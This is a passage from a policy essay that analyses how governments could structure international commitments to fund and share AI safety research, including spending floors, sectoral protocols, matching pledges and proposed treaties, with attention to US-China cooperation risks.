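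Withholding chips is a less suitable penalty for failing to do promised research, because it could also deprive safety researchers of computing power they need. The parties could instead offer free computing time to approved safety projects. But a laboratory might use the free time for work it had already planned and spend the savings on capabilities research, so the offer would need a maintenance-of-effort rule too.

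## What have governments agreed so far, and which research can rivals share?

The main international arrangements on AI safety research are all sectoral. By late 2026, various groups of governments had agreed to test AI models together, compare their methods or warn one another about serious incidents. Most of these promises are voluntary and are not independently checked. Rival governments have promised each other less than friendly ones have, partly because some safety research is risky to share.

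### Joint tests by public institutes

In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a founder. The network has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

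*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and 20 co-authors, describes some of the network's early work. In a pilot exercise, members tested a model with two software tools, Inspect from Britain and Moonshot from Singapore. The British and American institutes also jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024.

Bucknall and colleagues call such joint work "collaboration", as distinct from "coordination", in which states agree on a goal and then pursue it separately. Their example of coordination is a 2024 statement from Seoul in which ministers from 27 countries and the EU reaffirmed their shared intentions for AI. Collaboration is easier to verify, because a state can sign a statement of intent and do nothing, but the partners in a joint test will notice if it contributes no staff or results.

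### Shared money and donated computing

The Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The UK AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with more than £15 million. Its launch partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, British and Canadian research funders, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, and the companies Anthropic and Amazon Web Services.

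This is a sectoral commitment of inputs. The funders choose the field, and researchers propose the projects. One group of reviewers sees all the proposals, so it can avoid funding the same study twice, as separate national programmes might. However, the combined total doesn't show how much extra research the money pays for. Companies and charities supply part of the money, and any of the funders may have taken their share from other safety grants.

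In October 2026 the chip company Nvidia made a larger pledge. According to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026), Nvidia will give British researchers $50 million of computing power a year for five years, through cloud companies in the UK. The research will focus on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Recipients include Imperial College London and projects led by Oxford and University College London.

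Nvidia's pledge is an input commitment by a company, so it does not bind any government. The amount of computing it provides depends on the price Nvidia puts on each chip-hour, so a pledge that specified the number of hours and the type of chip would be easier to check.

### The Paris call

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted the meeting that produced the Paris call of 9 November 2026. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which draws on the French presidency's communiqué, the framework will build on the work of the institutes' network. Evaluators will pay particular attention to cyberattacks, to nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical threats, and to loss of control over AI systems.

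The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository. This is probably the easiest promise to check, since anyone will be able to see whether the repository exists and what is in it. But if developers decide for themselves which results are sensitive, they may leave out the most worrying ones.

Most of the other commitments concern conduct rather than research. Developers promised to disclose known risks, build in ways to shut their models down, and let qualified outsiders test them. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm and to give whistleblowers confidential channels. All the signatories promised better early warnings of serious incidents, which researchers could use to study what went wrong.

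The heads of state or government of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed the call, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), which cites the Canadian prime minister's office. Ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and four civil society organisations also signed. Others can join later.

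Several important participants did not sign. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that the leaders of Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom took part in the talks, as did the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, but it does not list their countries among the signatories. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* counts Japan as an initial supporter, which conflicts with the other accounts. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* names China, the United States, Google and Meta as absent.

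In a post quoted in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), Macron wrote that he had secured commitments "from everyone" on independent evaluation, incident alerts and the responsibility of developers. But some governments took part without signing. They may well support all three, but they have made no written promise that others could hold them to.

Their reasons for not signing are unclear. Libnanews reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called for more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the UK AI Security Institute and said he wanted AI to be prominent when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

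### An appeal to the United Nations

Seven weeks before the Paris meeting, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 political leaders endorsed it, including the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore and South Africa, and the president of the European Commission. The leaders of the United States, China, the United Kingdom and France were not among them.

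The leaders want developers to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also ask UN members to consider creating an institution that could set standards, support verification and convene governments when AI systems cross agreed capability thresholds. The statement does not define those thresholds or create the institution.

Its most relevant proposal for research is that countries in every region should have access to scientific expertise and trusted ways to evaluate models. This would help with safety work that depends on the weakest participant. But the leaders did not promise money for it, so a country without a testing team would benefit less from it than from a fund like the ozone treaty's.

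### The dialogue between the United States and China

After President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a separate dialogue between the two leading AI powers, the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue," on risks and benefits. It also announced a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents, but did not explain which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

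On 10 November, a week before leaving for another summit, in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for keeping people in command of the technology (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

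Two governments could exchange practices by describing tests they already use, without funding research to develop new ones. The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but if one government reported that an AI agent had broken into a power company's network, scientists would still need logs and probably access to the model to find out why. Neither government has announced that it will share these.

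Bucknall and colleagues note that the United States and China held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, their leaders agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. A restriction on one use of AI like this is easier to state than a research programme, but it is hard for an outsider to check.

### What kind of commitments are these?

The table compares the arrangements by form. "None announced" means that published accounts do not describe a check, so a private arrangement may exist.

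| Arrangement | Form | Does it bind governments? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes' network | Sectoral: joint work on testing | No | Members see one another's contributions to joint tests |
| Alignment Project | Sectoral: grants for one field | No treaty obligation | Funders can review the projects they pay for |
| September appeal | Sectoral: requests for testing, standards and incident reports | No | None announced |
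| Paris call | Sectoral: evaluation framework, repository and incident warnings | No | None announced, though the public can inspect the repository |
| US–China dialogue | Sectoral: testing practices and an incident channel | No binding duty announced | None announced |
| Nvidia's pledge | Company input: computing power for one field | No | None announced |
| State's aggregate target for safety research | None found | | |

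The last row does not rule out such a target, because a government could have set a share for its own research agency without mentioning it internationally. But none of these arrangements includes the scientists' 2023 proposal that governments spend at least a third, although several involve governments that already fund safety research.

Governments probably prefer to promise joint testing partly because it costs little. An institute can often join a test with its existing staff, whereas a finance ministry would have to find the money for a promise to spend a set share on research. Governments may also prefer testing because it helps them regulate AI at home. Neither reason is evidence that sectoral commitments produce more research.

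### What can go wrong when rivals work together?

Rivals have cooperated on dangerous technology before. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of a device that prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission. The design was simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets, and Americans were also safer if Soviet weapons could not go off by accident. The two countries later worked together on methods for verifying limits on nuclear tests.

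To judge which AI research rivals could share in this way, the 22 researchers consider four risks. One is that joint safety work could speed up AI development everywhere, as RLHF did by making models more useful as well as better behaved. Another is that it could help the partner that is behind catch up. A government might accept one of these risks and reject the other, since a leading state may welcome faster progress if it alone benefits.

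Joint work can also expose secrets that have little to do with AI. For example, researchers may need to know the weak points of a country's electricity grid to estimate how much damage an AI-assisted cyberattack could do to it. Finally, a partner could exploit the project itself by putting a hidden weakness, or backdoor, into shared software, or by using computing power provided for safety research to build something harmful.

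The researchers then apply the four risks to verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluation. The table combines the two risks about capabilities.

| Area | Effect on capabilities | Secrets at risk | What a hostile partner could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Small if they only confirm claims already made | Designs of chips and security at data centres | Hide a backdoor that lets it fake compliance |
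| Protocols | Small, because they write down existing knowledge | Few, unless the protocol is very detailed | Steer standards to favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Possible, because the same tools and computers have many uses | Details of national systems, if the project builds on them | Misuse computing power or insert a backdoor |
| Evaluations | Small directly, but some testing methods can improve a rival's model | Knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks | Compromise the models or systems used in a joint test |

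Bucknall and colleagues judge cooperation on verification and protocols to be less challenging than cooperation on infrastructure and evaluation. They base this on reasoning rather than measurement, and they do not advise against cooperation in the other two areas. None of them lists an affiliation with a Chinese institution, so Chinese officials might rate the risks differently. For instance, a government might worry more about inspectors in data centres if it believed the other side had better spies.

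### Why verification and protocols come out ahead

Verification can avoid revealing new capabilities because it starts from a claim. If a company says how much computing power it used to train a model, inspectors only need to confirm or reject that figure. An evaluator, by contrast, tries to discover what the model can do and may find an ability its developer did not know about.

The distinction isn't complete. Formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system meets a specification, can also reveal unknown properties of that system. Hardware for checking claims may require detailed knowledge of the chips it is attached to.

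Bucknall and colleagues suggest ways to reduce these risks. Engineers could design devices that don't require knowledge of the chip's details, and publish the design so that anyone can look for backdoors, with rewards for finding them. The Open Skies Treaty offers a precedent for limiting what inspectors learn. Its members allowed one another to fly over their territory and take pictures, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

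The United States and China would also find a verification device easier to trust if engineers from both countries had designed it together and tried to break it. If either country built the device alone, the other would have good reason to suspect a backdoor.

Protocols are written procedures, such as a shared definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting the files that make up a model. Rivals can write protocols together without giving each other access to their models. They can also agree on an outcome, such as preventing the theft of model files, and let each country choose its own security measures.

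But countries can compete for commercial advantage through standards. Under World Trade Organization rules, countries are supposed to use international standards instead of domestic ones that favour their own companies. Bucknall and colleagues argue that China has used this rule to justify imposing telecommunications standards that Chinese companies had largely promoted and that suited them. They consider such misuse the exception and think the most influential standards bodies still work well.

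Projects within the same broad area can differ greatly in how safe they are to share. In evaluation, a test for false or biased answers reveals little of military value, but a test for help with cyberattacks may reveal a great deal. Research on whether tests are reliable, such as checking whether the questions were in a model's training data, is also fairly safe to share. In infrastructure, general software for running tests is fairly safe too, but shared computing power would need much stricter controls. An agreement should therefore list particular projects as safe to share, not whole areas.

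### A comparison with the Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus divides research by its role in making AI safe, not by how risky it is to share. The first edition, from May 2025, treated research on society's resilience as part of controlling AI systems, while the 2026 edition makes it its own area, one of four. Applying Bucknall and colleagues' reasoning to the four areas gives a rough idea of what rivals could share in each.

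| Singapore research area | Easier for rivals to share | Harder for rivals to share |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing risks | How to make tests reliable | Tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| Building trustworthy systems | Basic theory with no link to a current model | Training methods that also make models more capable |
| Controlling systems | Ways to evaluate software that monitors an AI system | Joint tests that need access to each side's best models |
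| Making society resilient | Common incident definitions | Studies of weak points in power or water systems |

Every area has entries in both columns, so two governments that promised joint work on "control" could have very different projects in mind, and one might later find that its partner expected access to its unreleased models. Verification and protocols, which Bucknall and colleagues treat as separate areas, are spread across several Singapore headings.

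### The safest research to share may not be the most needed

Protocols mostly record what experts already know, so they are safe to share, but writing them produces few discoveries. Much of the understaffed research is harder to share. Silva, for example, found very few conference papers on controlling untrustworthy AI systems, deception, dangerous abilities or biological risks. Research on several of these subjects requires access to powerful models or knowledge that could help an attacker.

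Companies and governments may study a subject in secret, so a low number of papers does not prove that it needs more work. Bucknall and colleagues rate how safe each area is for cooperation but leave the benefits to later research, so governments can't decide where to cooperate from these ratings alone.

Suppose two rival states would each gain 3 from a joint protocol and lose 1 by exposing secrets. Each would gain 10 and lose 6 from a joint programme to test whether AI models can help with biological weapons. The testing programme is much riskier, but it leaves each state better off by 4, compared with 2 for the protocol. If the state with the more advanced models expects to lose 11 from the tests, however, it will refuse them, and the protocol will be the only one of the two that both accept.

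There are two reasons not to exaggerate this problem. First, the Singapore document attributes many recent incidents to a failure to use methods that already existed, so a protocol that spreads these methods could prevent harm without new discoveries. Second, verification research is relatively safe to share, and it is needed because much of the technology is years from being ready.

Joint work is also not always necessary, because scientists in rival countries can already use each other's published findings. But neither country can, on its own, produce a common incident definition or a verification device that both sides trust. Rivals may therefore do best to fund most research separately and reserve joint projects for work whose results both sides must accept.

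That approach works only if each country funds and publishes its separate research. Both have a reason not to, since each can free ride on the other's work, and neither the US–China dialogue nor the Paris call addresses this. Safe joint projects could even make the problem worse if governments cited them as evidence that they were doing enough.

### Objections to working with a rival

Opponents of cooperation mainly cite national security. They fear that officials will approve a harmless project but that scientists will then discuss methods with wider uses. Evaluators use such methods to find out the most a model can do, so a partner who learns them may also learn how to improve its own model. For example, the simple instruction to "think step by step" improved models' answers on many tasks, and some developers have since built it into their products.

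A test for a dangerous ability can also help someone build it. A military laboratory that wanted a model to be better at cyberattacks could use a detailed scoring system to check whether each new version had improved. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge both problems, which partly explain why they rate evaluation as harder to share.

Critics have some historical support. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and in 2015 its scientists introduced deep residual networks, which made it practical to train much larger AI systems. The same researchers say that foreign joint ventures of this kind significantly boosted China's technology industry. But Microsoft's scientists published their design, and American companies benefited from it too. The laboratory was also doing general AI research, which is more likely to strengthen a rival's industry than work on incident definitions.

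Refusing official cooperation would not stop the exchange of ideas. Since 2017, when China overtook the United Kingdom, American AI safety researchers have written more papers with colleagues in China than with those in any other foreign country. Most American safety papers have no foreign co-author, and the data end before 2023, so relations may have changed since. Even so, anyone who opposes a government programme on security grounds should show what risks it would add to those of existing contacts.

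Other critics doubt that voluntary promises work, even between friendly states. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the content of the Paris call but that it would fail without regulators to follow it up. His criticism applies most to promises about company conduct, because a developer may lose money by complying. It applies less to joint tests, because a government gets useful information by taking part. But a government that learned something embarrassing could still skip the next test.

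### What the American and Chinese governments want

The American government wants limited cooperation that does not slow its own companies. In his November speech, Bessent said the two countries should have "no illusions" about their differences and would continue to compete, but should work together to avoid misunderstandings. The Straits Times reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

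American domestic policy fits this position. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article, describes an executive order that Trump signed in June 2026. The order directs agencies to design a voluntary system in which developers would give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release. It focuses on cybersecurity and rejects compulsory licences. A government that does not require tests at home is unlikely to accept an international duty to require them, but it could share what it learns from voluntary tests.

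China's government also supports talks, although it describes them differently. The White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". China's statement of 26 September instead used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). This small difference shows why a research agreement would need a single text that both governments have approved.

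In its wider AI policy, China has argued for broad membership and equal access. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 called for all countries to have equal rights to develop AI and opposed exclusive groups that hold others back. In 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. China would therefore probably object to an agreement that kept safety results within a small group of countries, or that used access to advanced chips as a reward. It already faces American export controls meant to deny it such chips.

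China and the United States are closer in their testing policies than in their diplomacy. According to GCSP, Chinese standards set a threshold of roughly 10²⁶ training calculations for giving the most advanced models special treatment, and a draft American bill proposed a comparable threshold. The Shanghai AI Lab, with the organisation Concordia, has also written a framework that requires tests for extreme risks before release.

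According to the article, the major powers increasingly agree on four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI systems that their operators cannot control. Its heading describes these as risks "nobody disputes", but its text describes loss of control as the most debated of the four. Research on keeping AI under control depends heavily on that concern. Two governments could easily agree to test whether models help terrorists but disagree about how much to spend on a danger that one of them considers remote.

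## How could one agreement use both forms?

Governments that disagree about how much to spend on AI safety may still agree on particular pieces of work. One agreement could use both forms by setting a modest spending total for every party and adding specific commitments for the states that want them. Treaties on other subjects already use most of the mechanisms this would need.

### A framework with separate protocols

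A framework convention is a treaty that sets a general goal and leaves the detailed duties to later agreements, called protocols, which each state can accept or refuse. Kyoto is a protocol to the UN climate convention, and Montreal is a protocol to the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. For safety research, the framework could contain the definitions, the reporting rules and a spending target, and each protocol could cover one area. If states disagreed over one protocol, the others would keep working, which is also a main aim of the separate climate agreements that Barrett proposes.

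*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the case for using a convention with protocols for AI. Two of the researchers it discusses, Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, like this form because its duties can be precise where governments agree and the science is firm, and looser elsewhere. They accept that such a convention could be too broad, so they recommend listing the protocols at the start, with a timetable for negotiating each one, and deciding early how to verify compliance.

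Without those steps, states could join the framework and still have no real duties, as under the UN climate convention.

### A spending floor with reserved shares

A spending target can reserve some of the money for named areas and leave the rest free. In the earlier example, each of the two parties must now spend 12. Party 1 pays 1 for an evaluation result and 3 for an interpretability result, and Party 2's costs are either the same or the reverse. The table compares a free choice of how to spend the money with two restrictions.

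| Rule | Results if the parties have opposite strengths | Results if both find evaluations cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 12 evaluation, 12 interpretability | 24 evaluation, 0 interpretability |
| At least a quarter of the money for each area | 10 evaluation, 10 interpretability | 18 evaluation, 2 interpretability |
| Equal numbers of results in each area | 6 evaluation, 6 interpretability | 6 evaluation, 6 interpretability |

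When the parties have opposite strengths, they lose 4 of their 24 results by reserving a quarter for each area, compared with 12 under strict quotas. When both prefer evaluations, the reserve keeps some interpretability research going. But two interpretability results may be too few to be useful, and negotiators would have to choose the size of the reserve before they knew the costs.

### Matching pledges

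In the five-state example, where a project costs 3 and is worth 1 to each state, a state does best by letting the other four pay. The other four can remove this temptation by promising to pay 0.60 each only if the fifth state also pays 0.60. The fifth state then gains 0.40 if it pays and nothing if it refuses, because the project does not go ahead without its share.

The promise has to bind the four states in advance. Otherwise the fifth could refuse and wait, knowing that the others would still gain by going ahead without it.

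States can also match one another's spending incrementally. Suppose the research can be of any size, and every 3 units of spending give each state a benefit worth 1 unit. The table shows what happens when one state spends an extra unit and each of the other four responds.

| Amount each of the other four adds | Total extra spending | Value to the first state | Its net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.33 | −0.67 |
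| 0.25 | 2 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 1.67 | 0.67 |

A pledge to "add one for each one you add" is therefore ambiguous. The first state gains by spending more if each of the other four states adds one, but it still loses if they add one between them, or 0.25 each.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) makes the same point about the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, although both would gain if they both cooperated. A conditional commitment can solve this problem, but an unconditional one can't, because a state that promises to fund research whatever the others do lets them free ride.

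Countries might not need a treaty to match one another's commitments. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) proposes that each country pass a law stating what it will do if others do enough. The laws would then bind the countries to the largest set of actions that met every law's conditions. The idea comes from a pact among American states on presidential elections.

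In one example, country A offers to cut 1 billion tonnes of carbon for every 2 billion cut worldwide, up to 10 billion a year. Countries B, C and D each offer to cut 8 billion if the world total reaches 30 billion. The four offers total 34 billion, so every condition is met and all four laws take effect. Without A, the other three would reach only 24 billion and would owe nothing.

Under certain assumptions about what countries want, the theory predicts stable outcomes that no group of countries could improve on by acting alone. In simulations of a simple game, AI agents using the method did better than agents that could not negotiate, but did not reach the outcomes the theory predicts. Heitzig and colleagues suspect the learning software caused the shortfall. They describe their results in a fuller climate model as mixed. Their simulations assumed full compliance.

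That assumption would be especially important if states matched each other's research money. If one state relabelled $50 million of old work as new safety research, its partners might have to match it with new spending. Heitzig and colleagues also note that countries already acting without conditions have less left to offer. A government that had built a large safety institute on its own would be in this position.

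### Waiting until enough states join

Many treaties impose no duties until a minimum number of states have ratified them. In the five-state project, a threshold of five would give every state a reason to join, since each would gain 0.40 by joining and nothing by refusing. But any one state could then block the project. A threshold of four would remove that veto, but each state would again be tempted to stay out and let the other four join.

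For a technology with a tipping point, the threshold should be high enough to pass that point. In the earlier example of a safeguard made cheaper by research, the threshold would be three states. If only two adopted the safeguard, each would lose 1 a year until others followed.

Negotiators can also set the threshold as a share of the world's public AI research spending instead of a number of states. Otherwise, twenty governments with tiny research budgets might meet the threshold while paying for very little research. But a spending threshold would give the largest spenders more power to delay the agreement.

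A minimum can continue to apply after the agreement starts, as in the carbon capture proposal that the Belfer Center describes. This protects the remaining countries from having to carry the whole burden, but one departure could release all of them from their commitments. A research agreement would need a winding-down period so that teams did not lose their funding suddenly.

### A common fund and a joint laboratory

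A common fund like the ozone treaty's could pay for testing teams in states that can't afford them. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes AI development funds run through the United Nations, the World Bank and regional development banks. These would be partly modeled on the Global Environment Facility, which finances environmental projects. The AI funds would support research, infrastructure and public data in general, so a safety agreement would need narrower spending rules.

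It is easy to check whether a government has paid into a fund. The government can't count an old research project as its contribution, but it could cut its own safety grants to find the money.

A joint laboratory suits research that needs one large effort, or tools that both rivals must trust. But several proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would give such a laboratory a more dangerous task. Under Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, a Joint AI Safety Laboratory would build models trained with more than 10²³ calculations, as well as study AI safety. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose a similar international body with a threshold of 10²⁴.

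These laboratories would attract members by offering a share in the most powerful AI. Members would also have to trust one another with it, and disputes over control of the models could harm the laboratories' safety research. A laboratory that built only tests and verification devices would offer members less but expose fewer secrets.

### The conditional AI safety treaty

Scholefield and colleagues end their review by proposing a treaty with two triggers. A model whose training exceeds an agreed number of calculations must undergo tests by public AI safety institutes during its development. If the institutes find an unacceptable risk, the state responsible must ensure that development pauses. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and would need to include the United States and China.

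Parties would also require audits of developers' security and management, and cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers used. Governments would watch the supply of AI chips to check that others were complying.

The proposed provisions do not set a budget for safety research. Scholefield and colleagues expect companies, universities and the institutes to do the research, and want the institutes to report on technical progress every year. They reject the exemption that some other proposals give an international research laboratory, so a joint project would face the same tests as a company.

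The decision to pause depends on tests that are not yet reliable. The review quotes the UK AI Security Institute's view that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. A protocol on evaluations like the one in Agreement B could supply some of the research needed to make these tests reliable.

The main objection is that governments will not agree to such a treaty soon. Some of the researchers in the review cite rivalry between states, different approaches to regulation and slow ratification, and would prefer to strengthen existing organisations. Scholefield and colleagues accept that a treaty may require the public and politicians to see the risk differently. They reply that governments can introduce audits and incident reporting now, that incident reports may build support, and that the dangers are too severe and international to leave to voluntary measures. Audits and incident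 reporting would be useful in the meantime, but Scholefield and colleagues do not show that support for a treaty will follow.

### A draft agreement to halt superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes much further. It defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The proposed agreement's main limits would apply from the start, even if no test had revealed a danger.

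| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ calculations | Banned, apart from approved exceptions |
| Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations | Allowed with approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Training with fewer than 10²² calculations | Allowed without approval |
| Chip clusters more powerful than 16 H100s | Kept in monitored facilities |
| Research that could bring superintelligence closer or defeat verification | Monitored or banned |

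An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. The restrictions might end once researchers had spent years solving problems in AI alignment and experts agreed that their methods would work for superintelligence.

Under the draft, a technical body would lead research on better ways to monitor chips, with support from the parties, and could allow safety evaluations that exceeded the training limits. An appendix describes how governments might build up to the full agreement, although Scher and his co-authors call this path hypothetical and do not recommend it. The path starts with openness and confidence-building, including early work on verification and an unspecified amount of resources for international safety research. A larger effort to solve alignment comes after the limits are in place.

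Critics may object most strongly to the ban on research, but according to the draft, limits on computing power would not hold without it. One estimate suggests that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ calculations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could then train it without approval.

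That is a good reason to restrict some capabilities research if the trend continues. But officials would also have to decide when safety research improved capabilities enough to be banned. Laboratories would have a reason to describe their work as safety research under a ban, as they would under a spending target.

Scher and his co-authors concede that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should persuade leaders who understand it, and that governments can begin with less demanding steps. Their first argument depends on leaders accepting an estimate on which experts differ widely.

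### Agreement C

The conditional treaty and the superintelligence draft both rely mainly on particular limits and checks. Negotiators could instead combine the research commitments in Agreements A and B, as in a hypothetical Agreement C. Each party would spend at least 10 per cent of its public AI research budget on safety and publish the projects it counted. An independent auditor would check any projects it kept secret. This minimum would apply only to public money because governments control it directly.

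Each party would spend 40 per cent of its required amount on area protocols, 10 per cent on a common fund for testing teams in poorer states, and 50 per cent on any safety research it chose. It would have to join at least one of three protocols. A party with a public AI research budget of $2 billion would owe $80 million for protocol work, $20 million for the fund and $100 million for research of its choice.

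| | Evaluations | Incident analysis | Verification technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | States with testing teams, including those the fund supports | Any state | The leading AI states and others they accept |
| Starts when | Four states join | Ten states join | The United States and China both join |
| Deliverable | A shared set of tests, updated every year | A published analysis of each incident on a shared list | A device for checking how computers use their AI chips, built in a joint laboratory |
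| Check | Members try the tests on their own models | Anyone can compare the analyses with the list | Engineers from each member try to defeat the device |

Each protocol would expire after three years unless its members renewed it. States outside Agreement C could join a protocol without accepting the spending floor. The numbers are only examples, and negotiators of a real agreement would need evidence to set them.

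### If a party relabels existing work

Suppose the party with the $2 billion budget spends only $50 million on genuine safety research. It reaches $200 million by relabelling $150 million of old work on software reliability. Under Agreement A, it complies if nobody successfully challenges the label.

Under Agreement C, the party can count the old work toward the $100 million that it may spend as it likes. But the old work can't go into the common fund, and it won't produce the new tests or incident analyses that the protocols require. If auditors check the cost of those deliverables, the party has to find $50 million in new money.

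The reserved shares reduce the amount a party could relabel from $200 million to $100 million. A party with $100 million of genuine research could still meet the floor by relabelling the rest. It could also claim that a set of tests costing $30 million had cost $80 million. Agreement B avoids disputes over cost because it counts only deliverables, but under either agreement a party could present a test it had already built as new.

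### If a leading AI state stays out

Suppose the states that might join have public AI research budgets totalling $20 billion, and one leading AI state accounts for $8 billion. If that state stays out, the required safety spending falls from $2 billion to $1.2 billion. The evaluation and incident protocols can still start if enough other states join. The verification protocol can't start if the missing state is the United States or China, so parties would spend the verification protocol's share of the money on the other protocols.

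The absent state would have to accept the whole target or stay out under Agreement A, but it could still join the incident protocol under Agreement C. This flexibility could be valuable because the American government has shown more interest in exchanging testing practices than in accepting new obligations. But some states that would have accepted the floor might choose a single protocol instead.

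The parties could offer a matching pledge, for example to raise their own floor from 10 to 12 per cent if the leading state joins. Joining would then cost that state $800 million, if all of it were new spending, and bring in another $240 million of safety research funding from the others. Leaving aside any other benefits, the state would gain only if it valued each dollar of safety research at more than about 77 cents (800 ÷ 1,040).

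The same offer would be much more attractive to a small state. If its budget were $1 billion and the other parties' budgets totalled $19 billion, it would pay $100 million and bring in $380 million from the others. It would gain if it valued each dollar of the total at more than about 21 cents. Matching therefore gives the least incentive to the state with the largest budget, even though its membership matters most.

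An absent state is a greater threat to limits on AI development. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke considers a non-party that acquires enough chips to catch up with the leaders. Finke recommends letting parties withdraw with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre has taken. The superintelligence draft requires 12 months' notice and would make a departing state give up its large chip clusters. Agreement C could have a long notice period without leaving its parties exposed, because they would not have slowed their AI development. The notice would give research teams time to finish their work or find other funding.

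### If one research area proves useless

Suppose that two years after the verification protocol starts, engineers conclude that no version of its device can work. The party with the $2 billion budget has been spending $40 million a year on the protocol. If the protocol ran for ten years without a review, the party would waste another $320 million over the remaining eight years. Under Agreement A, the party could move the money at once, while under Agreement C it would lose at most another $40 million before the protocol expired.

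The party would then have to spend the $40 million a year on other safety research to stay above the floor. Under Agreement B alone, ending the verification protocol would reduce what the party owed. But if the party could choose which research to fund, it could more easily avoid the spending by relabelling other work as safety research.

If every member had to agree to close a protocol, a country whose laboratory received much of the money could block the closure. Under Agreement C, a protocol would instead end unless members voted to renew it. Finke notes that fixed terms are easy to verify and have good precedents, but that interested groups can organise around the renewal date. A council of experts could advise on whether to renew, although governments may disagree with its judgement.

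Members could limit such disagreements by asking the experts a narrow question, such as whether any engineer had defeated the device. But researchers might still learn from a failed device how to build a better one, and two years is a short time for difficult research. A party that remained optimistic could continue the work with the part of its budget that Agreement C leaves free.

### The cost of combining them

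Agreement C would need the checks of both simpler agreements. Auditors would have to apply a definition of safety research to public budgets, and technical experts would have to judge the quality of the tests, analyses and devices. A small government might struggle to report all its spending and also staff the negotiations for even one protocol.

It could also be expensive for an efficient state. The state that could deliver everything in Agreement B for $60 million would owe $200 million under Agreement C if its whole AI research budget were public. The extra money might pay for valuable research, but the state would have to believe that before signing.

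Governments could spread out the burden by first starting the protocols and publishing their safety spending without a required minimum. After two or three years, they would have better figures for setting the minimum. A maintenance-of-effort rule would stop states from holding down their spending while they waited.
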